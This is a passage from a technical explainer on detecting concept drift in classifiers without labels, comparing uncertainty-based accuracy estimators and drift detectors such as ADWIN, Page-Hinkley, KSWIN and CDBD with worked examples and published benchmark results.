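Entropy can even fall when the error rate rises. Suppose a classifier with a confidence of 0.90 on every input later meets a stream on which its confidence is 1 for 76 percent of inputs and 0.5, split evenly between two classes, for the other 24 percent. If it remains calibrated, its error rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, but its mean entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.24 bits. The mean of one minus confidence would rise from 0.10 to 0.12, matching the error rate.

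### Uncertain predictions and uncertain periods

Monitoring uncertainty in place of the error rate works only if average uncertainty rises when the error rate rises. A common argument for it is that uncertain predictions are wrong more often than confident ones. Baier and colleagues provide evidence of this with plots that divide predictions into ten groups by uncertainty. But this doesn't imply that average uncertainty will rise with the error rate, because the plots compare predictions with one another, whereas a monitor compares one period with another.

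Suppose a classifier receives three kinds of input, A, B and C:

| Kind of input | Error rate | Mean of 1 − confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The kinds of input with more uncertain predictions also have more errors. But if the stream at first consists only of B and later of equal parts of A and C, the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.175 while the mean uncertainty falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Because the classifier is underconfident on B and overconfident on C, a change in the mix can move uncertainty and the error rate in opposite directions.

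Under real drift, too, one of the two claims can hold without the other, as in the earlier case where the error rate on hard inputs rises to 45 percent while confidence stays the same.

A drift detector does not need full calibration, however. With only two kinds of input and a stable P(Y|X), the proxy rises and falls with the error rate as long as the classifier is less confident on the harder kind. Suppose the classifier in the easy/hard example were overconfident, with a confidence of 0.98 on easy inputs and 0.85 on hard ones. The proxy would rise from 0.046 to 0.085 as the mix changed. That is about half the true rise in percentage points, but it might still be large enough to detect.

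### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy as well as signaling a change. The simplest, average confidence, uses the mean confidence as the estimate. Kivimäki and colleagues add an interval around it. If confidence is calibrated, each prediction can be treated as an independent trial whose probability of being correct is its confidence, so the number of correct predictions in a window follows a Poisson binomial distribution. For a window of 500 inputs from the easy/hard example, the 95 percent interval for the error rate is about 10 ± 2.5 percent on the 80/20 mix and 17.5 ± 3.1 percent on the 50/50 mix. The intervals do not overlap, so one window could be enough to detect the change.

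Guillory and colleagues propose the difference of confidences, which corrects for a classifier's overconfidence on old data. In its simplest form, the method estimates current accuracy by subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the accuracy measured on old data. Suppose a classifier had an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.97 on old data, and its mean confidence is now 0.92. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 0.92, and the difference of confidences gives 0.90 − (0.97 − 0.92) = 0.85.

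The correction works best if the overconfidence stays the same. For an overconfident classifier, it beats average confidence whenever more than half of the original overconfidence remains. Kivimäki and colleagues write that it can do so only if the overconfidence grows, which is too strict. If the true accuracy in the example is now 0.87, the overconfidence has shrunk from 7 points to 5, yet the difference of confidences is off by 2 points and average confidence by 5. The correction does not help a drift detector, however, because subtracting the same constant from every value does not alter the changes between them.

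In its fuller form, the method uses a regression to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. Guillory and colleagues fitted the regression on artificially altered images and tested it on images that differed naturally from the training data, such as sketches. Its estimation error was about 46 percent lower than that of other methods. Using the difference in mean entropy instead of the fall in confidence worked less well.

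*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates the error rate by counting uncertain predictions instead of averaging their confidence. The method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate on that data. On new data, the share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. ATC can also use negative entropy in place of confidence. The confidence does not need to be calibrated, because any rescaling that keeps the predictions in the same order also moves the threshold, so the estimate stays the same.

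ATC can nevertheless fail where average confidence works. Suppose confidence on the hard inputs in the earlier example varies slightly around 0.70. On the 80/20 mix, hard inputs make up 20 percent of the stream and the error rate is 10 percent, so ATC sets its threshold to put half of the hard inputs below it. On the 50/50 mix, half of the hard inputs still fall below the threshold, and ATC estimates an error rate of 25 percent when the true rate is 17.5 percent. Kivimäki and colleagues found the same bias on simulated data with calibrated confidence, where ATC underestimated accuracy more as the shift grew.

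Garg and colleagues, by contrast, tested ATC on neural networks for images and text and found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Such networks often become more overconfident after a shift, and ATC's tendency to overestimate errors may have offset this.

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) point out in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that existing estimators still tend to overestimate accuracy under natural shifts, because networks can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They add a distance check to ATC. It measures each new input's average distance to its 25 nearest neighbors in the training data, using the network's internal representation. If that average exceeds the 99th percentile of distances on held-back data, the method counts the prediction as wrong regardless of its confidence. Over 13 image tasks, the check reduced ATC's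 estimation error by a median of 30 percent.

### Why no estimator works for every drift

Importance weighting estimates accuracy without using confidence. The method gives old labelled inputs more weight if similar inputs have become more common, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. In the easy/hard example, easy inputs get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.175, which is correct even for the classifier with constant confidence. But the weights become unstable when some new inputs were very rare in the old data, and the method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed.

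Some assumption about the drift is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues consider an analyst who knows the old joint distribution P(X,Y) and the new input distribution P(X) perfectly. They prove that even this analyst can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the drift leave just one possible new P(Y|X). Therefore, no single method works for every kind of drift.

A medical test can illustrate the result. Half of the patients are sick, and the test is positive for 90 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. A classifier that predicts sickness whenever the test is positive errs 15 percent of the time. Later, the share of positive tests falls from 55 to 34 percent, and there are no new labels. At least two explanations fit:

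- The drift is virtual, so a positive or negative result is as reliable as before. The error rate has then fallen to 13.5 percent.
- The disease has become rarer and only 20 percent of patients are now sick, but the test works as before on sick and healthy people. The error rate has then risen to 18 percent.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a classifier calibrated on the old data would give the same proxy, 13.5 percent. This would look like an improvement even if the error rate had risen. The second explanation involves real drift as well as a change in the inputs, because a positive test is now more likely to come from a healthy person.

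### Estimating more than accuracy

When one class is rare, a low error rate can hide serious failures. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek et al., 2025) describes confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which estimates the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. If a classifier predicts the positive class with a calibrated probability of 0.8, the method adds 0.8 to the expected true positives and 0.2 to the expected false positives. It divides negative predictions between true and false negatives in the same way.

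Suppose a fraud classifier flags 100 payments, each with a fraud probability of 0.8, and passes 900, each with a probability of 0.02. CBPE estimates 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 18 missed frauds. The estimated error rate is 3.8 percent, but by the same estimate the classifier misses 18 of 98 frauds, or about 18 percent.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE with XGBoost on eight real datasets from TableShift, a benchmark with both familiar and shifted test data. They drew 1,000 windows of 500 inputs from each test set. CBPE's estimate of accuracy is the same as the one given by average confidence.

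| Dataset | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Fall (points) | Estimation error after the shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 4.4 | 3.63 |
| Food Stamps | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 | 1.60 |
| Hospital Readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 4.1 | 1.94 |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.6 | 6.21 |
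| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 1.8 | 1.69 |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 1.1 | 0.14 |

Most of the estimation errors are small in absolute terms but large relative to the fall in accuracy. For ASSISTments, Diabetes, Hypertension and Income, the error was more than 80 percent of the fall. If the estimates were too high, as is common after a shift, the method detected less than a fifth of the decline on these four datasets. The smallest errors in the table must be averages in which overestimates and underestimates canceled out, because chance alone would produce larger errors in single windows of 500 inputs.

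The error in estimated accuracy depended mainly on calibration. On ASSISTments, calibration error rose from 0.26 percent on familiar data to 31.9 percent on shifted data, and across all the tests it had a correlation of 0.96 with the error in estimated accuracy. The benchmark does not show how much of each shift is virtual or real, so the results cannot separate calibration lost under virtual drift from changes in P(Y|X).

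A network trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts them and underconfident when it predicts rare ones. A single calibration temperature can make average confidence match overall accuracy while leaving confidence wrong for both groups, so the performance estimate fails when the class mix changes. MOVAL, an estimation tool described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), therefore fits a separate temperature, correction or threshold for each predicted class.

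Li and colleagues tested the approach on two sets of everyday images with artificially unequal classes and on photographs of skin lesions, covering 197 shifts. Most of the shifts were artificial distortions such as noise, but the lesion photographs came from seven collections made at other institutions. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimate in percentage points.

| Method | Same setting for all classes | Separate setting for each class |
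|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling followed by ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Separate settings for each class helped every method, and ATC gained more than average confidence did. MOVAL can also average several calibrated scores, including entropy, and Li and colleagues found such combinations the most reliable. But class-wise calibration still left large errors when the class mix changed greatly. When the test data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, it reduced the average estimation error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. These tests also compare fixed datasets, so they do not show whether the estimates would follow changes in a classifier's accuracy over time.

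## How does ADWIN turn a stream of uncertainty values into an alarm?

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and raises an alarm when the older and newer parts of the window have clearly different averages. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. Most monitors feed it the classifier's errors, but a monitor without labels can feed it one uncertainty score per input instead. The calculations are the same for both signals, but ADWIN's guarantees depend on assumptions that uncertainty scores may not meet.

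### The growing window

Whenever a new value arrives, ADWIN takes these steps:

1. It adds the value to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, and compares the difference between their averages with a threshold. It does this for every possible split.
3. If the difference exceeds the threshold for any split, it raises an alarm, drops the oldest data and tests the remaining window again.
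4. If no split exceeds the threshold, it keeps all the data and waits for the next value.

The window therefore grows while the average is stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator does not have to choose its length.

The lecture slides *Concept Drift* (Bifet, 2012) illustrate ADWIN with the window 101010110111111. If ADWIN splits it before the last six values, the older part averages 0.56 and the newer part averages 1. With common settings, fifteen values are too few for an alarm, whatever their pattern. The threshold for this split is about 1.2, but two averages of zeros and ones can differ by at most 1.

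### Two thresholds

The threshold has to allow for chance differences between the averages. Let n = n₀ + n₁ be the length of the window, and let h = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, which is large when either part is short. The operator chooses δ (delta), a small probability that limits false alarms. The stricter threshold is

ε = √( (h/2) × ln(4n/δ) )

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. The n inside the logarithm compensates for testing up to n − 1 splits. Because the inequality has to hold even when the values are as spread out as possible, the threshold is higher than necessary for a signal that varies little.

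The threshold used in practice takes account of σ², the variance of the values in the window:

ε = √( 2hσ²L ) + (2/3)hL, where L = ln(2 ln(n)/δ)

Menelaus, an open-source Python library of drift detectors, uses this version by default. It also replaces n with ln n inside the logarithm, which makes the correction for multiple splits much weaker. According to comments in the code, Bifet considered this sufficient in practice, but "totally rigorous performance guarantees" require the Hoeffding version.

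### A worked alarm

In the earlier example, the classifier's confidence was 0.95 on easy inputs and 0.70 on hard ones, and the mix of easy and hard inputs changed from 80/20 to 50/50. Suppose ADWIN has seen 1,000 values before the change and 1,000 after it, with δ = 0.002, and that all averages equal their expected values. When the window is split at the change, h is 0.002.

The Hoeffding threshold is √(0.001 × ln(4,000,000)), or 0.123. Mean entropy has risen by 0.178 bits, so ADWIN raises an alarm. The error rate has risen by only 0.075, which is too little to trigger an alarm if errors are monitored instead.

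For the variance-based threshold, L is 8.94. Entropy has a variance of 0.0805 over the whole window, so the threshold is 0.054 + 0.012, or about 0.066. The zeros and ones that record errors have a variance of 0.119, which gives a threshold of 0.077. The change in mean entropy is almost three times its threshold, while the change in error rate is just below its threshold. The last column of the table shows how many inputs after the change each signal would need to exceed the variance-based threshold.

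| Signal | Mean before | Mean after | Rise | Threshold after 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.405 | 0.584 | 0.178 | 0.066 | about 100 |
| 1 − confidence | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.034 | about 180 |
| Errors (0 or 1) | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.077 | about 1,100 |

The rise in the error rate is so close below the threshold of 0.077 that, in a real stream, an alarm would depend on chance. The measured rise has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so it would exceed the threshold nearly half the time.

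ADWIN detects the change faster from entropy than from errors because entropy is less noisy relative to the size of its change. Its mean rises by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the errors. The reason is clearest with one minus confidence, whose mean rises by exactly as much as the error rate but with an eighth of the variance. The error monitor also has to wait for its 1,100 labels.

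This speed is useful only if entropy tracks the error rate. Suppose the classifier is right on 95 percent of hard inputs, despite its confidence of 0.70. Entropy still rises by 0.178 when the mix changes, and ADWIN still raises an alarm after 100 inputs, although the error rate has stayed at 5 percent. The speed also doesn't help with real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the average entropy then stays the same however many inputs arrive.

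### What the theorem guarantees

Bifet's slides state a theorem with two parts:

- **False alarms.** If the true mean has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
- **Missed changes.** If the true means of the two parts of some split differ by more than 2ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or less.

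The second guarantee requires a change twice as large as the threshold. With 1,000 values on each side and the Hoeffding threshold, the change must be 0.247. The rise in entropy is smaller, so ADWIN will probably detect it, but detection is not guaranteed. The guarantee would cover the rise in entropy with about 2,000 values on each side, and the rise in the error rate with about 12,600.

The first guarantee applies to each step separately. With δ = 0.002 and a test after every value, the theorem allows an average of up to 200 false alarms in a stable stream of 100,000 values. Menelaus tests only after every 32nd value, which reduces this limit to about six. The true number may be far lower in both cases. The library's documentation describes δ as the maximum probability of a false detection without mentioning that this applies to a single test, so an operator could easily assume it covers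 the whole stream.

Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out a gap in the original proof. The proof treats the window's length as fixed in advance, but the length depends on earlier values, which determine where ADWIN cuts. They fill the gap with a bound that holds simultaneously for every possible window in a stream of T values. With δ = 1/T³, the probability of any false alarm in a stable stream is at most 2/T.

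This protection makes ADWIN slower to raise an alarm. For a stream of 100,000 values, the threshold used by Komiyama and colleagues is 0.263 with 1,000 values on each side of the split, so the rise in entropy would not cause an alarm until there were nearly 2,200 values on each side. Some later monitors use confidence sequences, bounds designed to hold at every step at once.

Komiyama and colleagues also analyzed slow changes. If the mean moves by at most b per value, the window tends to grow to a length on the order of b^(−2/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the window therefore grows about four times as long, and the mean changes about half as much within it.

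Comparing averages understates a gradual change. *The Window Dilemma* describes a signal whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. If a detector splits the window in the middle, the two averages differ by only about 5. Other splits do not help, because in a steady rise the averages before and after any split differ by half the total rise.

### Delta is not a minimum difference

According to Baier and colleagues, ADWIN signals a change when the means of two subwindows differ by more than its parameter, which they call α. But the default value they give, 0.002, is the default for the confidence level δ in scikit-multiflow, the library they used.

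The two readings have very different consequences. On a stable 80/20 stream, the average entropies of two successive groups of 1,000 inputs differ by more than 0.002 about 85 percent of the time by chance alone, so a detector that used 0.002 as a minimum difference would raise alarms almost constantly.

The readings imply opposite adjustments. A larger minimum difference would make the detector less sensitive, but a larger δ lowers the threshold and so makes it more sensitive. The effect is weak because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the worked example, raising δ a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.2, lowers the threshold for entropy from 0.066 to 0.043, and lowering δ a hundredfold raises the threshold to 0.084. A small adjustment can still matter in a close case. With δ = 0.004, the threshold for the errors falls to 0.074, and ADWIN signals the change it had narrowly missed.

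The wrong description does not invalidate Baier and colleagues' results, because they used a standard ADWIN implementation and tuned the parameter for each stream. But it would mislead a reader who set the parameter by hand to the smallest change in uncertainty worth detecting.

### How ADWIN saves memory

ADWIN groups the values into buckets and stores only the total and variance of each bucket, because storing every value and testing every split would soon take a lot of memory and computation. Each new value starts in its own bucket. Menelaus allows five buckets of each size, and when a sixth appears, it merges the two oldest into one bucket of twice the size. If this produces a sixth bucket of the larger size, it merges the two oldest of those as well.

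ADWIN groups the values in its window into buckets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the oldest values in the largest buckets. A window of 2,000 values needs at most 45 buckets, and a window of a million needs at most 90.

ADWIN tests only the splits that fall between buckets. This matters little for recent values, which are in small buckets, but ADWIN can locate an older change only approximately. A change 1,000 values ago falls among buckets of 128 values, so the nearest split it can test may be up to 64 values away.

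The bucket structure also affects what happens after an alarm. The scikit-multiflow documentation page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN* describes that library's detector as discarding all the data from before the change. Menelaus instead drops the oldest bucket, tests again, and stops as soon as no split exceeds the threshold. In the worked example, the first alarm comes about 100 inputs after the change and removes a single bucket of 128 values. Roughly 870 values from before the change remain, and they are likely to cause further alarms at the next few tests. Treating these alarms as one drift avoids repeated rounds of labeling and retraining.

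Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues found in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* that the original implementation of ADWIN spent 98 percent of its running time testing splits. They moved the tests to a separate thread and improved the code, which made ADWIN 274 times as fast. An uncertainty monitor rarely needs this speedup, because even the slower versions took only tens of microseconds per value, probably much less than a network needs for a hundred dropout passes.

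### What changes when uncertainty replaces errors

ADWIN's Hoeffding threshold assumes values between 0 and 1. Errors are always 0 or 1, but entropy can reach 2.6 bits with six classes, so the operator should divide entropy by its maximum, log₂ K for K classes. The software accepts any real number, which is partly why Baier and colleagues and Winter and colleagues chose ADWIN, and the scikit-multiflow documentation demonstrates it with values from 4 to 7.

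The variance-based threshold adapts only partly to the scale of the values. Its first term scales with them, but its second term is fixed and assumes they range from 0 to 1. With two classes, one minus confidence never exceeds 0.5, so the second term is twice as large as it needs to be. This is why one minus confidence needed 180 inputs in the worked example and entropy only 100. Doubling one minus confidence would remove nearly all of the difference. A signal with no upper limit, such as the variance that Baier and colleagues use for regression, needs a cap or a transformation before the theorem applies.

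Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the values are independent, but successive inputs in a stream are often alike. In *The Window Dilemma*'s test on a stream of electricity data, repeating the last label was correct 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for always predicting the most common class. Successive uncertainty scores are probably alike too, because a classifier tends to be equally unsure about similar inputs.

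If neighboring entropy values have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the average of 1,000 values is only about as precise as the average of 333 independent ones. On a stable 80/20 stream, this correlation raises the chance that a split into two groups of 1,000 causes a false alarm from about one in ten million to one in 500. Testing many splits repeatedly raises it further. An operator can reduce the correlation by, for example, passing on only every tenth score, but alarms then take longer.

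ADWIN compares the absolute difference between the two averages with its threshold, so a fall in uncertainty causes an alarm just as a rise does. *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) describes Baier and colleagues' detector as responding to a significant increase or decrease. ADWIN also responds to falls when it monitors errors, but a fall in errors always means that the classifier is doing better. Most operators who want to detect only harmful drift will want to compare the two averages at each alarm and ignore the falls.

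One weakness of this filter is that it would suppress the alarm if uncertainty fell while the error rate rose, as in the earlier example of the medical test.

The other weakness arises because ADWIN drops older data when it raises an alarm. Suppose the mix of easy and hard inputs changes from 80/20 to 95/5 for a while and then returns to 80/20. The filter ignores the alarm at the start of the easy period, but ADWIN still drops the data from before the change. When the mix returns to normal, the average entropy rises from 0.316 to 0.405 bits, which is enough to trigger an alarm after 1,000 inputs. The filter lets this alarm through, although the error rate has only returned to its original 10 percent. To avoid this, the operator can also compare the new average with a fixed one recorded when the classifier went into service.

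A retrained network may be more or less confident than the old one on the same inputs. If ADWIN keeps scores from both networks in one window, the replacement itself may trigger an alarm. The pseudocode published by Baier and colleagues does not empty the window after retraining, so anyone who follows it should add that step.

ADWIN compares only averages, so it cannot detect a change that leaves the average the same. For example, one minus confidence might be 0.05 on 80 percent of inputs and 0.30 on the rest, which averages 0.10, and later become 0.10 on every input. ADWIN would miss this change in the distribution. If the classifier is calibrated in both periods, that is an advantage, because the error rate is 10 percent in both. If the classifier is uncalibrated, a change in the shape of the distribution could be the only visible sign of a problem.

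### Page-Hinkley

The Page-Hinkley test also monitors an average, but it keeps a running sum instead of a window. For each value x, it updates the sum S:

S = previous S + x − (mean so far) − d

The constant d is the smallest change worth detecting. In a stable stream, S drifts slowly downward because of d. When the signal rises, S climbs, and the test raises an alarm once S exceeds its lowest past value by more than a threshold λ. This form of the test detects only rises, so a fall in uncertainty does not cause a false alarm. The version in Menelaus can detect falls instead.

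Page-Hinkley's settings are in the units of the signal. CapyMOA, another library for data streams, sets d to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default. With these values in the formula above, the change in the worked example would cause an alarm after about 340 inputs if the monitor uses entropy, but after about 1,100 if it uses one minus confidence, even though the classifier and inputs are the same. ADWIN needs much less adjustment to the signal because its threshold depends on the variance it measures.

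The Menelaus library multiplies the Page-Hinkley threshold by the running mean, so it partly follows the scale of the signal. With its defaults (d = 0.01 and a multiplier of 20), an entropy monitor would raise an alarm within about 50 inputs of the change. However, treating S as a random walk suggests that it would also raise a false alarm roughly every 4,000 inputs on a stable 80/20 stream. Page-Hinkley has no counterpart to δ, so an operator has to estimate the false alarm rate by simulation or from old data.

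### Kolmogorov-Smirnov windows

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every value v, it calculates the share of scores at or below v in each sample, then uses the largest gap between the two shares. The KSWIN detector uses this test to compare the newest values in a sliding window with a sample of the older ones.

Baier and colleagues applied KSWIN to the input features, using a window of 200 values and taking the newest 100 as one sample. The same test can monitor uncertainty scores. At a significance level of 0.002, it raises an alarm when the gap between two samples of 100 is at least 0.263. In the worked example, the share of inputs with low entropy falls from 80 to 50 percent, a gap of 0.30, so the test would probably raise an alarm once the newest 100 inputs all come from after the change.

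The fixed window limits which changes the test can detect. If the mix changes only from 80/20 to 70/30, the expected gap is 0.10, which the test will usually miss. After 200 inputs, the window holds nothing from before the change. ADWIN's window keeps growing until it detects a change, and it would need a little over 1,000 values on each side of this one.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects changes that leave the mean the same. For example, suppose one minus confidence is 0.05 for 80% of predictions and 0.30 for the rest, then changes to 0.10 for all of them. The mean stays at 0.10, but the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.80.

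Repeated testing is another weakness of KSWIN. Baier and colleagues note that it produces many false alarms when it tests each feature separately. Using a single uncertainty score means running one test per input instead of one per feature, but KSWIN still runs a new test for every input. Its significance level limits false alarms only within one test. The same is true of δ in ADWIN, except that ADWIN also corrects for checking several splits.

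Comparing distributions of scores is an established approach. By 2010, Žliobaitė had used statistical tests to compare distributions of predicted class probabilities. *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, from the documentation of the current software tool DataEval, describes a detector that compares the distribution of a model's confidence scores with a reference distribution.

### Divergence between confidence distributions

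*Drift Detection using Uncertainty Distribution Divergence* (Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany, 2013) describes Confidence Distribution Batch Detection (CDBD), which monitors the distribution of confidence in batches. Like Baier and colleagues' later detector, CDBD checks for drift without labels and requests them only after an alarm.

Lindstrom and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and treats the distance from the boundary as its confidence. CDBD sorts the scores of each batch of 100 documents into bins, and uses the first batch after training as a reference. It then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

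D = Σ P_i × log₂(P_i / Q_i)

The sum runs over the bins. For the easy/hard example with two bins, the reference is (0.8, 0.2) and the new distribution is (0.5, 0.5), so D = 0.5 × log₂(0.625) + 0.5 × log₂(2.5) = 0.32 bits. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so it does not show whether confidence has risen or fallen. It becomes infinite if a bin was empty in the reference batch but is not empty in the new one. The software has to prevent this, for example by adding a small number to every bin.

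CDBD sets its threshold at one standard deviation above the average divergence of the next five batches. Single batches often exceed this threshold by chance, so CDBD can require several to exceed it before raising an alarm. The 2/3 rule, for example, requires two of the last three batches to be above the threshold.

If the divergences of stable batches followed a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, 16 percent of them would exceed the threshold. The 2/3 rule would hold at about 7 percent of batches, and a 3/5 rule at about 3 percent. These rates are high for batches of 100 inputs, and they are uncertain because the standard deviation is estimated from only five batches.

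Lindstrom and colleagues tested CDBD on three collections of news articles and newsgroup posts and on two users' email. They changed which topic counted as relevant in the collections, while the email contained natural changes in spam. They made two versions of each text collection, a balanced one with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents and a skewed one with unequal numbers. They compared CDBD with WRABD, which monitors the error rate and needs every label. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes.

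| Dataset | No retraining | CDBD, 2/3 rule | Labels used by CDBD | WRABD, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, balanced | 78.0% | 83.9% | 14.5% | 83.7% |
| Reuters, skewed | 73.4% | 78.0% | 27.8% | 80.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups, balanced | 70.3% | 79.8% | 6.9% | 79.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups, skewed | 73.5% | 71.7% | 3.1% | 72.8% |
| News Sources, balanced | 59.7% | 80.8% | 5.6% | 82.8% |
| News Sources, skewed | 58.5% | 83.8% | 16.8% | 76.7% |
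| Spam-1 | 72.1% | 87.8% | 42.1% | 81.8% |
| Spam-2 | 80.9% | 93.2% | 24.1% | 92.6% |

CDBD did about as well as WRABD with far fewer labels. It made results worse on the skewed newsgroup data, which Lindstrom and colleagues attribute to a threshold that was too high. They chose the threshold after studying plots of the signal on parts of the same text collections, so the results on those collections may be too favorable. A simple method that had no detector and kept retraining on the most recent documents was more accurate than both on every dataset, but it needed all the labels.

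CDBD compares every batch with the same reference until it retrains, so it can detect a slow drift once the total change is large enough. When the stream returns to normal after an easy period, the divergence falls instead of causing a new alarm. But an unusual reference batch of 100 documents distorts every later comparison.

### Why DDM and EDDM do not fit

Baier and colleagues rejected DDM and its variant EDDM because both work only on a record of right and wrong predictions. DDM's formula for the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)/i), is correct only when every value is zero or one. In the 80/20 stream, one minus confidence averages 0.10, so the formula gives single values a standard deviation of 0.30. The true figure is 0.10, so DDM's margin for chance would be three times too wide. If entropy averages more than 1 bit, as it can with three or more classes, the formula requires the square root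 of a negative number.

EDDM measures the distance between consecutive errors, counted in predictions (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*). It declares drift when the average distance plus two standard deviations falls below 90 percent of that sum's highest past value. A stream of uncertainty scores has no separate errors, so EDDM has no distances to measure.

An operator who prefers detectors such as DDM can convert the scores into zeros and ones by counting every prediction below a chosen confidence as an error, much as ATC does when it estimates accuracy. With a cutoff of 0.80 in the worked example, the share of such predictions rises from 20 to 50 percent, and DDM would declare drift about 90 inputs after the change. Dar (2025) notes in *Concept Drift Detection Methods for Stream Data* that DDM responds mainly to increases, so a fall in uncertainty would not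 set it off. The conversion also discards all differences between scores on the same side of the cutoff. If confidence on the hard inputs fell from 0.70 to 0.55, DDM would receive the same zeros and ones as before.

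## Does it work on real and synthetic streams?

In the two main studies of this approach, retraining a network whenever its uncertainty changed almost always beat never retraining it. It is less clear whether timing retraining by uncertainty works better than following a fixed schedule. Baier and colleagues found that it did on every real stream they tried, but Winter and colleagues found that it did on only three of seven.

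### Uncertainty Drift Detection

Baier and colleagues released Uncertainty Drift Detection (UDD) in 2021 and published it in conference proceedings in January 2023. UDD passes the entropy of each prediction to ADWIN and, when ADWIN raises an alarm, retrains the network on the original training data and newly labelled recent inputs. The network makes 50 dropout passes per input for classification and 100 for regression, where it predicts a number instead of a class and UDD uses the variance of the outputs instead of entropy.

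Baier and colleagues trained on the first 5 percent of each stream, used the next 10 percent as validation data to set ADWIN's sensitivity, and tested on the remaining 85 percent. They adjusted the sensitivity until ADWIN raised one alarm on the validation data. If it raised none at the initial setting, they assumed that this part of the stream contained no drift and used the software's default.

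Each alarm requires experts to label 1 percent of the stream. With four alarms they label at most 4 percent of all inputs, but with 39 alarms they label up to 39 percent.

More retraining also means more labels, so Baier and colleagues gave three other strategies the same number of retrainings as UDD. The first retrained at random times and the second at even intervals. The third used KSWIN, which tests the input features for changes, and retrained only at its strongest alarms. They also tested a network that was never retrained, KSWIN with no limit on retraining, and ADWIN monitoring the true errors.

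### Two synthetic streams

Baier and colleagues generated two streams with known drift points. Friedman is a regression task with ten features, five of which have no effect on the target. Mixed is a classification task with six features, two of which are irrelevant. They created drift by changing the distribution of some features. They call a drift real if it affects the target and virtual if it does not, and they count an alarm at a virtual drift as a false alarm.

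| Stream | Detector | Average delay (inputs) | False alarms | Missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | UDD | 132.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Friedman | KSWIN | 65.7 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | UDD | 247.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | KSWIN | 50.3 | 11 | 0 |

UDD took two to five times as long as KSWIN to detect a drift but raised no false alarms. It did not signal at either virtual drift in the Friedman stream, which is the desired behavior for a detector that monitors the model instead of the inputs.

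However, the Friedman stream contains only three real drifts. UDD caught all three, but a detector that misses half of all drifts would do the same one time in eight. Both detectors had also been tuned on validation data known to contain one drift.

The way Baier and colleagues made the drifts also favors UDD. If they changed only the distribution of the features, as their description suggests, the rule that links features to target stayed the same. By the definition in the earlier sections, even their "real" drifts would then be virtual drifts that affect the model. Such drifts bring in unfamiliar inputs, which should raise the model's uncertainty. They did not test a change in the rule alone, and they acknowledge that UDD cannot detect one.

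### The real streams

Most of the real streams come from a public collection that Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) assembled in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*.

| Stream | Inputs | Task | Expected source of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 52,848 to 79,986 in the balanced versions | Identify the species and sex of a flying mosquito | Temperature |
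| Electricity | 45,312 | Predict whether the price will rise or fall | Supply and demand |
| Gas | 13,910 | Identify one of six gases | Aging sensors, changing concentrations |
| Rialto | 82,250 | Identify one of ten buildings in webcam images | Weather and light |

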